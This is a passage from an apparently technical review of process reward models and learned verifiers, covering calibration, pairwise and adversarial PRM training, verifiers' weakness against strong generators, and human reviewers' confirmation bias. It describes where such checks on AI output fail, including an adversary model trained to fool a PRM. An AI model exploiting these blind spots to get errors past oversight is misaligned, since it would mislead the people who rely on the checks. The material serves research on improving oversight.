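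BetaPRM was no better than the ordinary PRM at recognizing wrong steps. Their F1 scores on human-labelled steps were within about one point of each other for all four base models. Learning a concentration, κ, also does not guarantee calibrated scores. As Qiao and colleagues point out, BetaPRM does not account for differences between the generator used to produce the training labels and the one whose steps it scores, so κ can be high even when the score is much too high for a weaker generator.

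Qiao and colleagues try to allow for a weaker generator without collecting rollouts from it. Their method, BayesianPRM, trains several PRMs and combines their scores in two stages. First, a separate network, trained on held-out rollout counts, gives more weight to the PRMs it predicts will be accurate on the given prefix. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each PRM's weight by e^(−r/τ), where r is that PRM's score and τ sets the strength of the effect, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two PRMs with equal weights give 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.7. With τ = 0.2, the lower score gets 88% of the weight and the combined score is 0.55.

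Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates of success and better selection on problems with images. The labels are rollout counts of the kind that BetaPRM uses, with a fifth of them set aside for the weighting network. But the combined score cannot be lower than the lowest individual score. If every PRM was trained on a strong generator's rollouts and they all score a prefix at 0.9, the result is at least 0.9, even if the current generator would succeed only 30% of the time. The correction is largest where the PRMs disagree, which may happen for reasons unrelated to the generator's strength. Where the plain average was already right, the correction makes the score too low.

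### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM, the full version of Agrawal and colleagues' pairwise training, aims to improve discrimination instead. About 26,000 of its training pairs come from PRM800K, and each matches a correct next step with a wrong one. The rest use later steps from the same solution as the wrong continuations, on the grounds that a step can be true and still come too early. One of their examples is writing down the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

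Training starts with the pairs that the original PRM already scores far apart and moves on to closer ones. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because they consider those too hard to learn from reliably. Discarding them makes training more stable but also removes the worst cases of overrating from the data.

On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1% after retraining, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. In the earlier batch of 1,000 steps, 860 of them correct, the retrained PRM catches 31 more wrong steps but rejects 72 more correct ones, so its total mistakes rise from 134 to 175. It may still be preferable if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. ReasonEval-7B changed similarly. Over the rounds of training, the share of wrong steps it accepted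 fell from 79% to 62%, and the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 14%.

Stricter scoring alone could explain part of this change, and raising the cutoff would have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two PRMs over a range of cutoffs, and PRISM had the better trade-off on PRMBench, so it did improve discrimination there. Their theoretical argument is weaker evidence because it assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong ones, yet fewer correct steps passed the cutoff after training.

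The PRM improved little on the natural errors in ProcessBench. In the last round of training that Agrawal and colleagues report for this benchmark, it found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

| ProcessBench subset | Errors found, before → after | Error-free solutions accepted, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
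| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8% → 57.8% | 83.4% → 72.6% | 66.1 → 64.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues also tested PRISM on 100 MATH500 problems, AIME 2024 and programming tasks. They report improvements of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and up to 22% in guided search, with especially large gains when a Llama model rather than a Qwen model wrote the solutions. Because they used only 100 MATH500 problems, chance probably exaggerates the largest gains somewhat.

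In reinforcement learning, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with each PRM as the reward:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad problems | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Only the GSM8K gain is clearly larger than chance. The difference on MATH500 is eight problems out of 500. Accuracy didn't improve on AIME and fell slightly on Minerva and the olympiad problems. The comparison also leaves out the generator's accuracy before training, so it is unclear whether either PRM improved the generator.

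### Why PRISM's scores need recalibration

PRISM's loss, −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding a constant to every score at a prefix doesn't change the loss. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 give a loss of 0.60, and so do scores of 0.40 and 0.20. But with a cutoff of 0.5, a verifier would accept both steps in the first case and reject both in the second.

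The constant can also differ between prefixes. A wrong step at one prefix could then score 0.75 while a correct step at another scores 0.40, and no increasing curve could correct both scores. Fine-tuning starts from a PRM already trained on labels with cross-entropy, which probably keeps most scores from drifting that far, but the pairwise loss does not prevent it.

The loss can produce overconfidence as well. PRISM's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference m between two of them can't exceed 1. Suppose the PRM can tell only that step A has a 75% chance of being the correct one of the pair. The average loss is

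−0.75 ln σ(m) − 0.25 ln σ(−m),

which has its minimum at m = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Since that is out of reach, the best available scores are 1 for step A and 0 for the other. A developer who wants to read such scores as probabilities has to recalibrate them on labelled steps first, and Agrawal and colleagues report no calibration figures for the retrained PRM.

The absolute level of the scores can also affect which answer is selected. In their best-of-N tests, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give one answer and score 0.2 each, while a single solution with another answer scores 0.7. The single solution's answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Adding 0.1 to every score changes the totals to 0.8 and 0.9, so the other answer wins. Raising every score by the same amount brings this rule closer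 to a majority vote.

### Training against an adversary

PRISM's wrong steps come from a fixed dataset, so a generator under training may produce errors that the PRM has never seen. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) addresses this by training a PRM together with a second model that is trained to fool it. This adversary rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong verdict. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, so that it keeps catching older errors.

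The method needs worked solutions but no human labels for individual steps. An automatic check decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the original. This check is a weak point because it could count a valid step that uses a different approach as an error, and the adversary would earn points for producing it.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four generators and report that average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing PRM. The gains came from unfamiliar problems. On OlympiadBench, accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher than with a PRM trained on tree-search labels, but on MATH500, which has the kind of problems used in training, it was equal or lower for every generator.

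This training rewards a PRM for telling correct steps from wrong ones, even if its probabilities are miscalibrated. If a step is correct with probability f and the PRM accepts it with probability p, the PRM's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2f − 1). For any f above 0.5, this is highest at p = 1, so the PRM is rewarded most for accepting a step with certainty even when the step is only 60% likely to be correct. Juneja and colleagues add terms that discourage extreme outputs, which weakens this incentive but doesn't make p match f. The training also uses an even mix of correct and wrong steps, whereas correct steps are usually more common in ordinary solutions. A PRM trained this way may be harder to fool, but we would need labelled examples from its actual use before we could read its scores as probabilities.

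## How far can a learned verifier be relied on as a check?

A verifier whose scores can't be read as probabilities may still be a useful check, depending on what people do with the scores. Park and colleagues point out that monitoring a model, abstaining from an answer or dividing up a computing budget requires probabilities, not just a ranking. Each use tolerates different faults:

| Use | What the verifier must do | What can be wrong without much harm |
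|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several solutions to a problem | Score correct solutions to that problem above wrong ones | The numerical values of the scores |
| Letting high-scoring steps skip human review | Give accurate probabilities near the cutoff | Scores far from the cutoff, if they fall on the right side of it |
| Directing a reviewer to likely errors | Give low scores to most of the wrong steps | The numerical values, and a tolerable number of false alarms |
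| Deciding how many solutions to sample | Estimate this generator's chance of success | The order of finished solutions, if another score ranks them |

The Qwen PRM's results on PRMBench support the second use better than the third. In the earlier batch of 1,000 steps, which contains 140 errors, the PRM rejects 83 steps, and 43 of those are wrong. A reviewer who read 83 steps picked at random would find only about 12 errors, so the PRM is a good guide to which steps to read first. But 97 errors remain among the 917 steps it accepts, so its acceptance of a step is little reason to leave that step unread.

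### When a score can replace a review

Let L be the cost of missing an error and C the cost of having a person review a step. Suppose for now that the reviewer always finds the error if there is one. A step with a calibrated score s is wrong with probability 1 − s, so accepting it unread costs (1 − s)L on average. Skipping the review is cheaper when

(1 − s)L < C, or s > 1 − C/L.

If missing an error is 50 times as bad as doing a review (L = 50, C = 1), the threshold for accepting a step is 0.98. At exactly that score, accepting the step and reviewing it have the same expected loss of 1.

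Suppose that steps scored 0.98 are right only 87% of the time. The expected loss from accepting one is 0.13 × 50 = 6.5, but anyone who trusts the score will calculate it as 0.02 × 50 = 1 and be indifferent between accepting the step and reviewing it. The same 11-point error at a score of 0.5 would not affect the decision, because those steps go to the reviewer either way. The problem can be hard to see in the overall ECE. If one step in 20 scores about 0.98 and all other scores are calibrated, the overconfidence adds only 0.0055 to the ECE.

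Checking the steps a verifier accepts takes more labels than one might expect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of these steps are wrong, an auditor could label a random sample of 149 and find no errors. But if the true error rate were 1%, the sample would contain at least one error, and so fail the test, 78% of the time. With a sample of 1,000 steps, an auditor could find ten errors and still put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%. These figures assume that errors occur independently, and more labels are needed if errors cluster within solutions.

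The gate also treats each step separately, although one wrong step can invalidate a whole solution. If each step in a 50-step solution has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the solution has a 61% chance of containing no errors (0.99⁵⁰). At 97% per step, that chance is 22%. A difference of two percentage points per step, which would look small in a calibration test, cuts the share of error-free solutions by almost two thirds.

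The condition about earlier steps matters because the overall share of correct steps doesn't determine how many solutions are sound. Suppose instead that 99% of all steps in 100 such solutions are correct, so that 50 of the 5,000 steps are wrong. Only 50 solutions are sound if each error falls in a different one, but 99 are sound if all the errors fall in the same one.

At the gate's threshold of 0.98 per step, a 50-step solution has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.9% per step, and an auditor would have to label roughly 2,900 steps without finding an error to confirm it. Auditing whole solutions takes just as much work, because establishing 95% reliability requires 59 solutions without an error, or 2,950 steps. An answer key would save most of this reading, but only on problems with known answers.

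### A sampling decision that relied on the scores

Park and colleagues' sampling rule puts a decision of this kind to the test. Stopping too early risks a wrong answer, while continuing costs computing time. The rule uses the score for a problem to decide how many solutions to draw, up to 64. These are the results on MATH500:

| Generator | Accuracy, uncorrected scores | Accuracy, corrected scores | Share of the 64 drawn, corrected scores | Accuracy, all 64 drawn |
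|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 46% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 62% | 36% | 64% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 80% | 34% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 86% | 31% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 84% | 23% | 85% |

With the uncorrected, overconfident scores, the rule stopped after about one solution, so accuracy was the same as for a single attempt. When Llama-3.2-1B generated the solutions, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with all 64 solutions. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it was only about five points lower.

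The last column shows that using the same PRM's uncorrected scores to pick one of 64 solutions more than doubled Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy, even though those scores were useless for deciding when to stop.

On AIME, the corrected scores saved few samples. Compared with drawing all 64 samples, accuracy fell from 27% to 18% for R1-Qwen-7B but rose from 12% to 19% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These changes are probably mostly chance, since there are only 60 problems and the number of samples hardly changed.

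The rule's target was a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, which 64 samples can't provide if the generator succeeds less than about 7% of the time. Park and colleagues always drew the maximum 64 samples on such problems, but they note that a system could instead say "I don't know" or pass the problem to a more capable model. With their corrected scores, passing these problems on would be a cautious policy for these generators, but it would send most AIME problems to the more capable model.

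### Errors by stronger generators

The evidence for verifiers is weaker when the generator is highly capable, which is when oversight matters most. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model also judged the others' solutions, writing out its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. They measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that easy problems would not distort the comparison.

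Verifiers accepted most correct solutions regardless of the generator, but they caught far fewer errors from strong generators than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Example solutions suggest that this is because a weak generator's solution often contradicts itself, while a strong generator's may miss a case early on and then stay consistent with that mistake.

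Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the drop. A strong generator makes fewer real errors, so a larger share of its recorded errors are correct solutions marked wrong, which a good verifier should accept. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to catch correct answers that automatic grading had missed, but this wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong answer in the key itself.

Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions by either generator. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 3 (0.95/0.32) for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only about 1.1 (0.95/0.83) for Qwen3-32B. If the weaker generator is right half the time, acceptance raises the probability that its solution is correct to 75%, whereas if the stronger one is right 90% of the time, acceptance raises it only to 91%. The stronger generator's accepted solutions are more reliable, but almost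 entirely because more of its solutions were correct before verification.

A better verifier brought only limited gains when Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With either verifier, filtering out rejected solutions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the three generators in that comparison, by at most about ten percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong solutions, levelled off at around 65% even as their own problem-solving ability increased. One cause may be that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so they reject correct solutions when their own answer is wrong.

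These verifiers are now old, so the plateau may not apply to current ones. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted only about a fifth of the wrong steps that strong generators wrote. Oversight depends on the gap in capability between the generator and the verifier, and a developer's newest model may have no equally capable verifier except a copy of itself.

### Judging work that has no answer key

In the mathematics experiments, researchers could check afterwards whether the verifier was right. Much of the work that developers might want to automate, including AI safety research, has no answer key. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could judge proposals for safety research. Anthropic explains in its summary that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks, even though people often disagree.

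Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When researchers felt strongly confident in a judgment after discussion, the pair they hadn't talked to agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another researcher would match the label 77% of the time.

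The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the other models scored no better than chance. A score of 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Models released after Fable 5, such as Kimi K3 and Opus 5, did no better.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test.

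A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The time limits support this for the people, since researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

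Models do much better when experiments can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result on each task with less than half as much computing for experiments. *TASTE* didn't include that model, and choosing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from comparing proposals. Still, the contrast suggests that models' research ability may be advancing fastest where results are easy to measure, which is also where outside checks on a verifier are easiest to get.

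### Calibration against disagreeing experts

Without an answer key, one can compare a verifier's probabilities only with what people say. Suppose that each researcher independently prefers the truly better proposal with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

For 77% agreement, a must be about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of the benchmark's labels. If it reported complete certainty, it would look overconfident by 13 percentage points. At the original agreement rate of 53%, a is 0.62 and the perfect judge would look overconfident by 38 points.

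Shared mistakes create the opposite problem. If all the researchers overrate fashionable methods, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and a model that copies the preference will look well calibrated. This is a real possibility when ten people from one fellowship programme and one research centre supply all the labels. From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how methods or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading won't settle those disagreements, though it could settle the 17% they attributed to someone misreading the proposal.

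The filtering that made the labels more reliable also limits what the benchmark can show about calibration, because it removed close calls, where a good verifier should give probabilities near 0.5 and refer the decision to someone else. The benchmark is also small. If 20 pairs received a score of about 0.8, the observed accuracy would have a standard deviation of nine percentage points even if the verifier were perfectly calibrated.

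An organisation could gather some of the missing evidence by picking outputs at random from those its verifier accepts and having several experts examine each one for hours instead of minutes. The experts shouldn't see the verifier's scores, since those could influence their judgements and make the verifier appear better calibrated than it is. For research proposals, the results of completed projects would provide another check. But if researchers carry out only the highest-scoring proposals, they won't learn whether the rejected ones were better, so they would need to carry out a few of those as well.

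Researchers can measure how many errors a verifier misses by testing it on solutions with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts described the errors in most of the flawed solutions, so the dataset can be used to test whether a verifier found the actual mistake or rejected the solution for some other reason. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, but worse at locating the flaw.

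Test collections like this don't reveal how often errors occur in new work, but in principle one can infer that from the verifier's acceptance rate. If it accepts a share A of all new solutions, a share T of correct ones and a share F of wrong ones, then A = πT + (1 − π)F, so

π = (A − F) / (T − F),

where π is the share of solutions that are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 92% of new solutions. An audit team assumes that it accepts 95% of correct solutions and measures an acceptance rate of 32% for wrong ones, using errors by a weak generator. The formula gives π = 95%, and 98% of accepted solutions would be correct. But if a strong generator wrote the new solutions, and the verifier accepts 83% of its errors, π is only 75% and just 77% of accepted solutions are correct. (The 32% and 83% are Qwen2.5-72B's rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.) On the first reading, the solutions could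 skip review under the 0.98 rule. On the second, nearly a quarter of them are wrong. An audit therefore needs errors from the generator it is meant to oversee.

### People as the fallback

The review gate's threshold holds only if the reviewer always finds the error. If the reviewer catches only a share d of errors, a review prevents an expected loss of (1 − s)dL, and the threshold becomes 1 − C/(dL). With d = 0.5 and the earlier values of C and L, it falls from 0.98 to 0.96. With a worse reviewer, it is rational to skip more reviews because each prevents less loss, but the total harm from missed errors rises.

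Recchia and colleagues' data suggest that d can be low even for experts. On a set of difficult medical questions, a single clinician judged solutions with an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the best model, and correctly described the error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 80%. Clinicians did better as a group. On surgical questions, a majority vote of three matched the best model at classifying individual sentences. When arguments reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the flaw in 40% of them and human annotators in 26%, though the annotators may also have disagreed about what counted as the main flaw.

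A reviewer who knows the model's conclusion faces a further difficulty. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer and then saw GPT-4's answer. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate.

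After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards its wrong answers than its right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct.

Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. They answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

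Accepting every one of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so the human review didn't improve accuracy. The published averages don't show how many wrong answers people overturned, but we can estimate it roughly. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. If participants kept 90% of its right answers, their overall accuracy of 74% means they corrected about 26% of the wrong ones. At those rates, people reviewing 1,000 answers that were already 98% correct would fix about five errors and overturn 98 correct answers.

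An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were right more often after shorter conversations with the model, and most often when they didn't consult it at all. This would happen if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can raise the combined score without anyone detecting a model's mistake, and it gives no protection once the model knows more than the person on every question.

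The experiment with freelancers is a hard test of human oversight, since the participants weren't specialists and had little time. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results give little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds. Specialists reviewing work in their own field would probably do better. But anyone who plans to send a verifier's doubtful cases to people should measure how well those people judge them, and preferably collect their first opinion before showing them the model's.

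### Adding a check or replacing one

One argument for using imperfect verifiers is that the alternative is often no check at all, since nobody can read every step that a widely used model writes. A verifier can also help without catching every error. The Qwen PRM directs a reviewer to errors much faster than chance, and it doubled a weak generator's accuracy by choosing among its solutions. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main training run, a judge that never saw the reference answers improved the generator as much as the answer key did.

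Several imperfect checks can also catch more errors than a single check. If two verifiers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 9% escape both. But suppose that a fifth of all errors are plausible enough that both verifiers miss them, and that each verifier independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% of errors, but now about 21% escape both. Verifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same errors, and human reviewers may miss some of them too.

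Relying on a learned verifier is hardest to justify when its acceptance replaces a review that would otherwise have taken place. The errors that pass are then the most convincing ones, and nobody is assigned to look for them. Verification also tends to weaken as generators improve, while people have more reason to trust the output. Even a verifier that was calibrated on ordinary samples may be miscalibrated on output that search or training has selected for high scores. In work such as research planning, where mistakes could be serious and slow to emerge, there may be no labels to reveal the problem.

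On present evidence, it is reasonable to use a verifier as an additional check, with low scores triggering a review. The main risk is that reviewers become less careful when a verifier gives the work a high score. Letting high scores replace review needs much stronger evidence, from recent audits of the same generator on the same kind of task, with enough labels near the cutoff. Such labels can be obtained fairly easily in mathematics and programming. *TASTE* gives no support for letting any of the models it tested judge research proposals alone.

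Outsiders rarely have the evidence to judge how well developers' own verifiers meet this standard. Agnihotri and Kapoor reviewed reports on three prominent models trained with learned judges. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge, guided by written criteria. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against such criteria, and Kimi K3 was trained with a judge that writes its own criteria and ranks candidates in a tournament. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, who develop a competing judge, none of the reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, although the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

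The omission matters less for training, because in a tournament the judge only has to pick the right winner in each comparison. It would matter a great deal if a developer used the same judge to decide which outputs people could leave unread. The most useful figure to publish for that purpose would be the error rate among outputs the judge accepted with high confidence, broken down by task and by the model that produced them.
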